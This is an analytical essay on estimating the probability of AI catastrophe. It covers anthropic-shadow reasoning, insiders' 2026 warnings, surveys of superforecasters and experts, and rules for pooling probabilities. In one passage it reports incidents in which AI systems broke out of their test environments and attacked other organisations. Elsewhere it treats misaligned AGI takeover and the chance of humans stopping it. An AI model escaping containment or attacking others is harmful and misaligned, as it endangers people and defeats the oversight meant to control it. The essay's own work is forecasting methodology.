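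*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out a toy model of the effect. Suppose each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending all life. Histories with few eruptions are much more likely to leave survivors. On average, survivors will find eruptions in only one period out of 11, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they see.

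Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should raise their estimate. He argues that their survival is evidence of a low rate, and that the two effects cancel. The table illustrates this with people who look back over 11 periods and find exactly one eruption. It compares true rates of one eruption every two periods and one every 11.

| Observation | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Rate it favours |
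|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39.1% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 281 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| **Both** | **0.054%** | **3.9%** | **1 in 11, by a factor of 72** |

People who worry about the anthropic shadow look at the second row and overlook the first. Finding exactly one eruption in 11 periods would favour the lower rate by the same factor of 72 if eruptions were harmless, so their deadliness makes no difference once people know how many there were.

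Thomas argues that people can learn from an observation even if they could not have observed anything else. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and has studied Earth's history. An eruption that ended life on Earth would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's, so Jill could have discovered that one had happened. She can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about Earth. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack, not Jill, which is not evidence about volcanoes, so he can draw the same conclusion.

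Toby Crisford uses Russian roulette to make a similar point in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. A player picks one of two guns at random, pulls the trigger and survives. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. Someone who plans to use the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for someone who plans to switch. The player therefore has a reason to keep the same gun, which wouldn't be true if survival taught them nothing.

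This argument has not fully settled the matter. Thomas says his analysis depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances, which is contentious when the outcome affects how many observers exist. Crisford found that the shadow could return if there were very many inhabited planets and observers treated themselves as a random sample of only those living at the same point in their planet's history. He thought limiting the sample this way was arbitrary. His all-things-considered view was that there was a high chance he had missed something, because so many smart people accepted the anthropic shadow.

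If Thomas is right, Robins's second reason was a mistake, because survival can be good evidence even when nobody could have observed anything else. Thomas defends a calculation in which humanity's 200,000 years of survival favour a natural extinction rate of one in 100 million per year over a rate of one in 14,000 by about a million to one. But the calculation doesn't cover human-made dangers such as powerful AI, because it works only for threats that were present throughout those 200,000 years, as asteroids and volcanoes were.

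Jill could have watched humanity die out at any time, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her. She would still learn almost nothing about AI from humanity's survival up to 2026, because for nearly all of that time no AI could have killed anyone. Robins was therefore right to stop counting bare survival, but for the reason Shapira gave him in 2025, not because of the anthropic shadow.

The anthropic shadow is an even weaker reason to disregard failed predictions. Robins's original list of failed doomsayers included Malthusians, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, and people who thought global totalitarianism was inevitable. Many people would have lived to see those predictions come true. On Thomas's reasoning, failed predictions of extinction count too. If doomsday preachers had been reliable, humanity would probably be gone, so our survival is evidence that they were not.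 The only remaining reason to drop this part of the factor is Robins's argument about the reference class, which better supports a smaller discount than no discount.

### The case for trusting calm insiders

In June 2025 Robins argued that AI developers, and to a lesser extent American and Chinese officials, had the best technical knowledge and access to secret information, so they should be the first to see signs that a dangerous AI was coming. Yet the companies were racing ahead, and officials talked mostly about economic growth and competition. Robins admitted that both groups had reasons to play down the risk, but said they were not suicidal. He thought Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would stop development if he believed that AI would kill him and his child.

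In the debate, Shapira disputed that insiders were calm. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk from AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war, and he said that surveys of people in the AI industry seemed to put the median chance of doom above 10%. Robins replied that he meant people with privileged access, such as senior intelligence officials and those at the top of the leading labs. This narrower definition makes the evidence weaker, because intelligence officials keep secrets and the public would hear little from them whether or not doom was coming.

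Shapira also doubted that secret knowledge was much use in a fast-moving field. He guessed that the best-informed person in 2023 knew less about where AI was heading than ordinary people did in 2025. A reader of Robins's original post, who worked in government, said that Robins vastly overestimated how much top officials knew about new risks. The reader would have left those officials out of the analysis.

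By August 2026 Robins agreed, and called his earlier argument politically naive. He now thought that some developers believed AI's benefits justified the risk of extinction, some didn't mind if AI replaced humanity, and others wanted to stop but couldn't while their competitors continued. He thought officials had either missed the danger or kept quiet to protect their careers. In the debate, Shapira had said that continuing can also seem to be in a company head's own interest, because they can expect a wonderful life if AI goes well and may feel unable to prevent a disaster if it doesn't.

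All these objections raise the probability that insiders would seem calm even if doom were coming. Suppose that in a doomed world insiders have a 60% chance of missing the danger and, if they see it, a 50% chance of keeping quiet. They would then seem calm in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, of doomed worlds. If they would seem calm in 90% of safe worlds, the factor is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. To get a factor of 0.6, Robins would have had to believe that insiders would seem calm in only 54% of doomed worlds, and so had a 46% chance of recognising a coming catastrophe early and saying so in public.

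### What the factor implies if insiders speak out

A factor for silence also limits how much alarm can count as evidence for doom. Let s be the probability that insiders stay silent if doom is not coming. A factor of 0.6 means that they stay silent with probability 0.6s if it is coming. The probabilities that they speak out are what remains in each case, so the Bayes factor for speaking out is:

(1 − 0.6s) / (1 − s)

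| Chance of silence without doom (s) | Chance of silence with doom (0.6s) | Factor if insiders speak out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 48% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 54% | 4.6 |
| 95% | 57% | 8.6 |

The factor for insiders staying silent is 0.6 in every row, but the factor for speaking out depends heavily on how rarely insiders would raise the alarm in a safe world. Someone who thinks they would almost never do so without good reason should be very worried when they do.

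In 2025, however, Robins told Shapira that if people deep inside the companies began to show worry, he would make the factor "much weaker", moving it towards 1. That treats alarm only as a lack of reassurance, whereas every factor in the table's last column is above 1.

Insiders did speak out in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including leaders at all the major ones, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". As Robins reported, it called for the US government to help deliberately slow progress across the industry because of the risk of losing control of AI. In September, after Robins's new estimate came out, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally.

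The evidence from governments was more mixed. Robins noted that in June the Trump administration had temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models because it feared that foreign adversaries would use them for catastrophic cyberattacks. This shows concern about people misusing AI, which is different from concern that AI might escape human control.

Robins responded to the change by dropping the factor. If he had instead kept his 2025 belief about silence and applied the formula, his inside view of 42.22% would have risen to 51% with s at 50%, or to 77% with s at 90%.

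Dropping the factor is consistent with one of the two reasons he gave. He said he should never have deferred so much to insiders, because they can miss or ignore risks. If their behaviour has nothing to do with the real danger, silence and warnings both have a factor of 1. But he added that the experts had become much more vocal about catastrophic risks. That matters only if what they say is informative, in which case he should have replaced the old discount with a factor above 1 rather than just removing it.

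There are good arguments against the larger factors in the table. The 2026 warnings followed public incidents in which AI systems broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. Robins had already counted incidents of this kind in his inside view. If insiders were mostly reacting to events that everyone could see, their statements add little new evidence. A company also gives up much less by signing a statement than by stopping work on its own, and someone who thought the risk was only 5% could sign it in good conscience.

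Warnings can also make a catastrophe less likely. Robins had raised, from 20% to 30%, the chance that humans would stop a misaligned AI, partly because companies and officials were responding to the incidents. In worlds that end in catastrophe, insiders may stay quiet until it is too late. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement could therefore be evidence both that the danger is greater than it seemed and that people are more likely to deal with it. It is unclear which effect is larger, so a factor near 1 is defensible even for someone who thinks insiders know a lot.

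Robins could test whether he had really changed his mind about insiders by asking what he would have done if they had stayed silent through 2026. If he would still have dropped the discount, he has stopped treating their behaviour as evidence. If he would have kept it, he is counting their calm as good news but not their alarm as bad news.

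## Deciding how much weight other forecasters deserve

Robins based his 2025 discount on three considerations, but later kept only the low estimates of superforecasters. He cut their weight from 80% to 60%, but deferring to them still lowered his estimate from an inside view of 42.22% to 17.42%. Whether he deferred too much or too little depends on what question the forecasters were answering and how well their skill carries over to it.

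### What each group estimated

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute repeats with new questions every few weeks. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Institute's summary, gives the experts' answers for two futures: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The summary leaves out the superforecasters' medians, so the superforecaster figures below are the ones Robins quotes.

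AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026. The answers date from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A smaller poll, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, covers people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security.

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
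|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
| AI experts, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| AI experts, assuming rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
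| AI safety leaders (59 people) | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI researchers (1,580 in the survey) | December 2024 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Definitions account for some of the spread. A permanent AI dictatorship that killed few people would count in the last two rows but not in the first three. A looser definition can push the numbers much higher. MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel thought 18 of them had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The survey defined "catastrophe" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.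 A sufficiently expensive cyberattack would qualify, so someone could agree with both that panel and the superforecasters' 0.1%.

Another part of the spread comes from how fast people expect AI to improve. The experts' median for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid future as in the slow one. Robins thinks AGI is 95% likely by 2040, so the rapid row is the better comparison for him, although it assumes even faster progress than he expects. Given AGI, his inside view is 42.22% / 0.95, or about 44%, against the experts' 10%. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between 42% and 2%, and it is mostly about how dangerous advanced AI would be rather than when it will arrive.

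Despite their low figures for catastrophe, the superforecasters expect AI to cause serious harm. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts gave this 62% and the public 35%. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.88% for global catastrophe by their 70% gives about 1.3%, which is roughly the chance they give that serious harm will be followed by a global catastrophe. The figure is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. It suggests they think people will contain the harm, and some wrote that warning events would lead to protective rules before the death toll got anywhere near 10% of humanity.

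This helps Robins more than the 0.88% alone, because it points to one of his inputs. He gave humans a 30% chance of detecting and stopping a misaligned AGI, and the forecasters who expect warnings to work imply that this figure is far too low.

### Who is in the sample

AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks people at frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, adds that surveys of this kind may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

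Selection can change a survey's result by a factor of ten. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 1,321 researchers answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when organisers at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to an audience before a public event. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the wording and answer format and to two years of progress in AI. The survey of safety leaders also has a selection problem. One commenter pointed out that AI ethicists who dislike talk of existential risk are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

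Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in what year machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Researchers' views about extinction are presumably no firmer than these views about their own field. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10%, since a person can think a disaster 10% likely and worry more about things that are already happening, but it suggests that many researchers don't treat the 10% as a number to act on.

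### The figure Robins relied on in 2025

Robins's original discount used an older and much lower number, 0.12% by 2100. It came from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in the spring of 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the "concerned" group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The Institute had chosen the participants because they disagreed about AI risk, so we can't infer from the 0.12% what superforecasters think in general.

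The definition was also unusually strict, counting only extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse" in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. It would have excluded an AI that seized power forever but ran a booming economy and kept two million humans alive. When the Institute asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic gave 1%, about eight times the figure under the strict definition. One participant commented under Robins's post that many of the sceptics expected AI to be a very big deal but found extinction hard to believe. His own P(doom) was 20–30%, but he put extinction below 5%.

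The Institute's larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had run from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It was less selective about participants' opinions, but its best-known results cover all risks combined, not just AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 20% and 6%. "Catastrophe" again meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Individual answers about AI varied so widely that the medians leave out most of the range of opinion. According to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the 5th to 95th percentile range for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about one in a million to 37%, with superforecasters and experts combined.

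Robins was therefore right to switch to the 2026 survey. Its superforecasters' median for 2100 is 20 times the number he had used before, though for an event that could happen more easily. Not all skilled forecasters give low figures. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a well-known forecasting group, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

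### The forecasters' record

Forecasters mostly become superforecasters by doing well in geopolitical tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how they are selected and cites research showing that they stayed accurate on geopolitical questions over several years. That is strong evidence of skill at forecasting elections, wars and treaties. We can now test this skill on technology, because 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

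The superforecasters did badly on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
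| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' view. The four results are not independent, because they all reflect language models improving much faster than either group expected, though the experts were less surprised. The true combined factor is therefore probably closer to the ratio in a single row than to the product of all four, which is about 65.

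On the climate technology questions, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts are optimistic about technology in their own fields, and this happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

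Robins argued that if superforecasters missed so badly on AI's capabilities, they might miss by a similar margin on its risks. This worry is reasonable, but correcting their capabilities forecast can raise their risk estimate only so far. Suppose, for illustration, that their 2.4% by 2100 comes from a 25% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, times a 9.6% chance that it then does. If powerful AI were certain, the risk would rise only to 9.6%. It would reach Robins's 42% only if the superforecasters had also badly underestimated how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe, which olympiad results don't measure.

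Superforecasters may also have corrected the mistake. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts, at least on this measure, so a forecaster who gives them less weight in 2026 because of what they believed in 2022 may be adjusting for an error they no longer make.

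The most important question for P(doom) is whether people who forecast the near future well also have a particular view of the long-term risks. If the most accurate participants had all given low estimates, that would be a good reason to lower one's own. But the Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, in both directions. Nearly all the participants were good forecasters, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best and worst groups, so any correlation with skill would have been hard to detect. By contrast, members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The test also favored people who expect nothing unusual to happen. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that always predicts no change, partly because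 many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. That algorithm would put the chance of any unprecedented catastrophe at zero. Expecting nothing unusual therefore earns good scores on short-range questions and also produces a low P(doom), whether or not the low P(doom) is right.

We will learn little about which forecasters to trust from the absence of a catastrophe. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 10% and the superforecasters say 0.88%, then getting to 2050 without one will favour their forecast over the correct one by a factor of 0.9912 / 0.9, or 1.1. We will learn more from questions about AI itself. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

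### The argument for deferring

Lewis's case for deferring starts with two equally well-informed and careful people who disagree. A stranger who knew nothing else about them would have no reason to favour either, and so would split the difference. If I am one of the two, I should do the same, because the fact that a view is mine isn't evidence that it's right. And if the other side is a thousand people, many of whom know more than I do, I should end up very close to their view.

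In the tournament, taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, which gives some support for relying on the median. One blogger's chain of multiplied guesses is an individual forecast, so this probably applies to it too. However, a median cancels only errors that differ from person to person. If nearly everyone starts from the thought that nothing like this has ever happened, the median will reflect that starting point.

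Robins's comparison with vaccines, where he thought a confident sceptic should defer to the experts, is weaker support for deference on AI. Vaccine experts would soon find out if they were wrong, but nobody forecasting AI catastrophe gets that kind of feedback. The comparison therefore supports some deference on AI, but much less than on vaccines.

Deferring to other forecasters also requires deciding which ones to defer to. Someone who wants to be modest about AI risk can move towards superforecasters at 2.4%, AI researchers at 10% or safety leaders at 25%. Lewis's symmetry argument gives no reason to prefer one of these groups, so anyone who picks one is still relying on their own judgement about who is worth listening to.

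### The arguments against

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacked this kind of deference, which he called "modest epistemology". His main example is the Bank of Japan. He had sided with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money and thereby greatly reducing the country's growth, though he was not an economist and the bank's officials were eminent. When the bank later loosened its policy, the economy did better, much as those economists had predicted. Yudkowsky thought the officials had erred because they had no personal stake in getting the answer right. He concluded that before deferring to an institution, we should ask whether anyone in it would gain by finding and fixing its mistakes.

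Superforecasters pass this test on next year's elections but fail it on the year 2100, because nobody will score those forecasts. Writers who predict doom fail it for the same reason, so the test lowers the weight of both sides' opinions. A crank could also use it to justify ignoring physicists. Yudkowsky's remedy was for people to check their own judgement with bets and experiments. Robins could do that by publishing probabilities for a few dozen questions about AI that will resolve within a year or two, and comparing his scores with the superforecasters'. He has no such record yet, and a person without one should probably expect to do about as well as the educated public did in the tournament.

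Shapira objected in the debate that a person who understands an argument directly has less need to ask what others make of it. In terms of Bayes factors, this is often correct. Suppose a forecaster gives a low estimate only because she thinks people could unplug a dangerous AI, and a reader has good reason to believe this wouldn't work. Her estimate should then hardly change the reader's, because he has already considered and rejected her only reason for it.

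People can feel sure they understand an argument when they don't. If a careful person reads the same argument and rejects it, that is some evidence that the first reader missed a flaw. How much that evidence counts depends on the claim. Robins can hardly claim direct understanding of the points he admitted were guesses, such as whether intelligence leads to morality. He had a stronger claim to it when he said that rapid progress since 2025 had made a long delay before AGI less likely.

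A different reason for caution is that sceptics don't agree on why doom is unlikely. Some think progress will stall and others think AI will be friendly, while a third group expects governments to step in. Imagine one sceptic from each camp. Each gives their own favourite obstacle a 90% chance of preventing doom and each of the other two only a 10% chance, given that the rest have failed. All three arrive at the same P(doom):

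0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1%

Three forecasters can independently put the probability of catastrophe at 8% while disagreeing about every obstacle to it. Suppose there are three obstacles, and each forecaster gives a different one a 90% chance of working and the other two a 10% chance. If we average their opinions one obstacle at a time, each obstacle has a 36.7% chance of working, and the chance that all three fail is 0.633³, or 25%. But each forecaster might know far more than the others about the obstacle they trust. Then we should believe each of them about that obstacle, which gives 0.1³, or 0.1%. The same three answers can support a figure anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, depending on who knows what. We can't learn this from a table of medians, but we can from the forecasters' written explanations, which are the most neglected part of these surveys.

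### Setting a weight

For a non-specialist like Robins, the evidence supports giving other people more than half of the weight. He has no forecasting record, the groups he might defer to do much better than the educated public, and his own chain rests on several admitted guesses. It doesn't support giving all of that weight to superforecasters. They were no more accurate than domain experts overall and were less accurate about AI, so AI researchers and the Institute's expert panel should have a share of it. The exact numbers will still be a matter of judgement, but working through these steps should make them easier to defend:

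1. **Match the event and the deadline.** Robins's inside view is the chance of doom at any time from an AGI built by 2040. He compared it with the superforecasters' 0.88% by 2050, when their 2.4% by 2100 was closer to what he was estimating.
2. **Match the assumptions.** If the inside view takes rapid progress for granted, look for forecasts that do the same.
3. **Find out how people got into the sample.** An average from people chosen for their opinions shows only what the organisers were looking for.
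4. **Look up the group's record on the nearest questions that have resolved.** Compare it with a simple rule such as "no change", and with your own record on the same questions if you have one.
5. **Read the reasons.** A reason you had not thought of deserves more weight than one you have already examined and put into your inside view.
6. **Swap the numbers.** Imagine that the superforecasters had said 25% and the safety leaders 2.4%. If you would now trust the superforecasters more, or less, you have been choosing your experts by their conclusions.
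7. **Write the weight down before working out the result,** together with the lowest and highest weights you would consider reasonable.

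## Combining one's own probability with someone else's

A forecaster who has settled on a weight still has to choose a formula. In August 2026 Robins gave superforecasters a weight of 60% and took an ordinary weighted average of his inside view and their median estimate:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

He did this after deciding he couldn't simply assign a Bayes factor to someone else's forecast, because Bayes' theorem alone is "underspecified" in such cases. He called the 60% largely arbitrary and said he could just as easily have averaged logarithmically. With the same weight, that would have given 4.9%.

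### What the Bayes factor would need

Robins didn't know how likely the superforecasters were to say 0.88% if doom is coming, or if it isn't. To estimate those two probabilities, he would need a model of how the forecast depends on the truth and on evidence he already has. If the superforecasters say 0.88% mainly because AI has never killed large numbers of people, which he already knew, the factor (the first probability divided by the second) should be close to 1. If they have good evidence that he hasn't seen, it could be far below 1.

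Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept that treating another person's credence (their degree of belief) as evidence is correct in principle, but they doubt that people have the prior probabilities this requires. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university, for example, has no prior opinion about what that professor believes. The full calculation also grows very quickly, covering more than 300,000 possibilities for two propositions and two other people who report in steps of 10%. So they and others have looked for shortcuts that need only the reported numbers.

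### Three formulas

Let p be a person's own probability, q the other person's, and w the weight on the other person.

The **linear average** is the one Robins used:

result = (1 − w) × p + w × q

The **logarithmic average** does the same with the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to a weighted geometric mean of the odds:

result odds = (odds of p)^(1 − w) × (odds of q)^w

The **multiplicative rule**, which Easwaran and colleagues defend under the name "Upco", uses the other person's odds as the Bayes factor:

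result odds = (odds of p) × (odds of q)

Robins's 42.22% corresponds to odds of 0.731, and the superforecasters' 0.88% to odds of 0.00888. The logarithmic average with a 60% weight on the superforecasters is 0.731^0.4 × 0.00888^0.6, which gives odds of 0.052, or a probability of 4.9%. Multiplying the two odds gives odds of 0.0065, or a probability of 0.6%.

| Weight on superforecasters | Linear | Logarithmic |
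|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 21.6% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 70% | 13.3% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |

At a weight of 60%, switching from the linear to the logarithmic formula lowers the combined probability more than raising the weight to 80% would. Robins discussed the choice of weight at some length but mentioned the choice of formula only briefly.

### The Bayes factor inside an average

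Robins in effect assigned a Bayes factor, because any change from one probability to another implies one. His final probability of 17.42% corresponds to odds of 0.211. Dividing that by his starting odds of 0.731 gives a factor of about 0.29, which is not far from the 0.2 he chose by feel in 2025. He therefore treated the superforecasters' estimate as about 3.5 times as likely if humanity is safe as if it is doomed.

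But the implied factor depends on his inside view. The next table changes only that, keeping the superforecasters' probability at 0.88% and the weight at 60%.

| Inside view | Factor implied by the linear average | Factor implied by the logarithmic average | Factor in the multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.0089 |
| 42.22% | 0.29 | 0.071 | 0.0089 |
| 90% | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.0089 |

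With either average, as with Robins's 2025 arithmetic, the more worried a person is, the more strongly the same forecast counts as evidence against doom. This makes sense only if the forecast is mainly evidence about whose reasoning is sound.

### When the linear average fits

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which each formula produces exactly the right probability. The linear average is exact when one of several cases applies, nobody knows which, and each weight is the probability of its case. Robins reasoned in roughly this way. He thought he should defer almost completely to the superforecasters if they were perfectly calibrated, but be much more hesitant if they tended to neglect AI risk, as he suspected. His 60% can therefore be read as the probability that their approach to the question is sound, with his own model as the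 alternative.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear average for a similar situation. A person who knows nothing about a subject asks two experts for a probability. They say 10% and 1%, and the person has no idea which to trust. The linear average is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If each expert is equally likely to be the right one, 5.5% is the fair betting price.

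Easwaran and colleagues have several objections to the linear average. One is that the answer can depend on the order in which a person hears other opinions. If Robins split the difference with the superforecasters and then with AI researchers, whose median is 10%, he would end at 15.8%. If he met the researchers first, he would end at 13.5%, and if he averaged all three numbers at once, he would get 17.7%. He can avoid this dependence on order by setting everyone's weight at the same time.

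Their objection about new evidence is harder to answer. Suppose something happens that both Robins and the superforecasters consider twice as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. If they each update first, to 59.4% and 1.7%, the average with 60% weight on the superforecasters is 24.8%. If Robins averages first and then doubles the odds, he gets 29.7%. The logarithmic average gives 9.4% either way.

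But the two linear answers differ only because the weights stayed fixed. Robins's model gave the event a higher probability than the superforecasters' did, so the event is also evidence that his model is sound. Bayes' theorem raises the weight on his model from 40% to 48%, and with the new weights the average of the updated figures is 29.7%. Someone who uses a linear average for this reason should expect to revise the weights whenever the two sides had given different probabilities to what happened.

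A linear average also can't go outside the range of the numbers in it, even when it should. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example in which two equally good doctors independently work out a dose. One is 97% sure of the answer and the other is 96% sure of the same answer. Each should become more confident after hearing from the other, since they are unlikely to have both made the same mistake. The multiplicative rule gives 99.9%, while the linear average would make the first doctor slightly less sure.

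### Separate evidence and a shared starting point

The multiplicative rule is exact when both people are well calibrated, started at 50%, and then gathered evidence independently of each other. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes the rule as effectively adding the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about objective chances, such as how biased a coin is.

These conditions don't hold for AI risk. To use the rule as it stands, Robins would have to believe that superforecasters are about 113 times as likely to say 0.88% if humanity is safe as if it is doomed. The rule's answer of 0.6% is also lower than both inputs. Because the rule's neutral point is 50%, Robins's 42.22% counts as mild evidence against doom, although he meant it as a warning.

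The remedy is to change the neutral point. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California who want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. They all know that 80% of days there are sunny, so a friend who says "80%" has added nothing. For two people who began at the same probability, the corrected formula divides by the starting odds, so that the shared background counts only once:

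result odds = (odds of p) × (odds of q) / (starting odds)

For Robins and the superforecasters, the result depends almost entirely on the starting point:

| Shared starting point | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86.6% |
| 0.88% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 42.22% | 0.88% |
| 50% | 0.64% |

The first row follows from the assumptions, though it looks absurd. If everyone began at 0.1% and the superforecasters' own research raised their estimate to 0.88%, they found evidence for doom. Robins found much more, and the two bodies of evidence add up because they are separate. In the fifth row, Robins's own estimate is the starting point and only the superforecasters have learned anything since, so he should adopt their number. Robins called their low median "significant evidence" against his view. Under this rule, it is evidence against doom only if they started above 0.88%,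 and nobody asked them what their starting probability was.

### Different readings of the same evidence

Robins and the superforecasters have mostly seen the same AI systems and incidents and many of the same arguments, so multiplying their odds would count this shared evidence twice.

The logarithmic average is more cautious. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, describe two people with the same prior who each watch a different 100 tosses of the same coin. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. If they pool their opinions about the coin's bias logarithmically with equal weights, the result is what one of them would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Their combined evidence was 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the pooled opinion has the right proportion but is too cautious, as if there were only half as much data. If both people had seen the same tosses, the pooled opinion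 would be exactly right, because the second report would add no evidence.

If the two people had different priors, the logarithmic average blends those as well. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that someone may want only the other person's evidence and not their prior. This matters for Robins because his distrust of superforecasters is partly about their habit of starting from past frequencies. He can't remove the effect of that habit from the 0.88% without knowing how the forecasters got there.

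Easwaran and colleagues suggest another approach for people who read the same evidence differently. Two weather forecasters study the same data and each put the chance of rain at 55%. Each is 75% sure that the data support a 60% chance of rain and thinks there is a 25% chance that they support 40%. Their agreement is evidence about how to read the data, so they should multiply their odds for the two readings. That makes them 90% sure of the first reading, which puts the chance of rain at 58%. The combined estimate can't go above 60%, however many forecasters agree.

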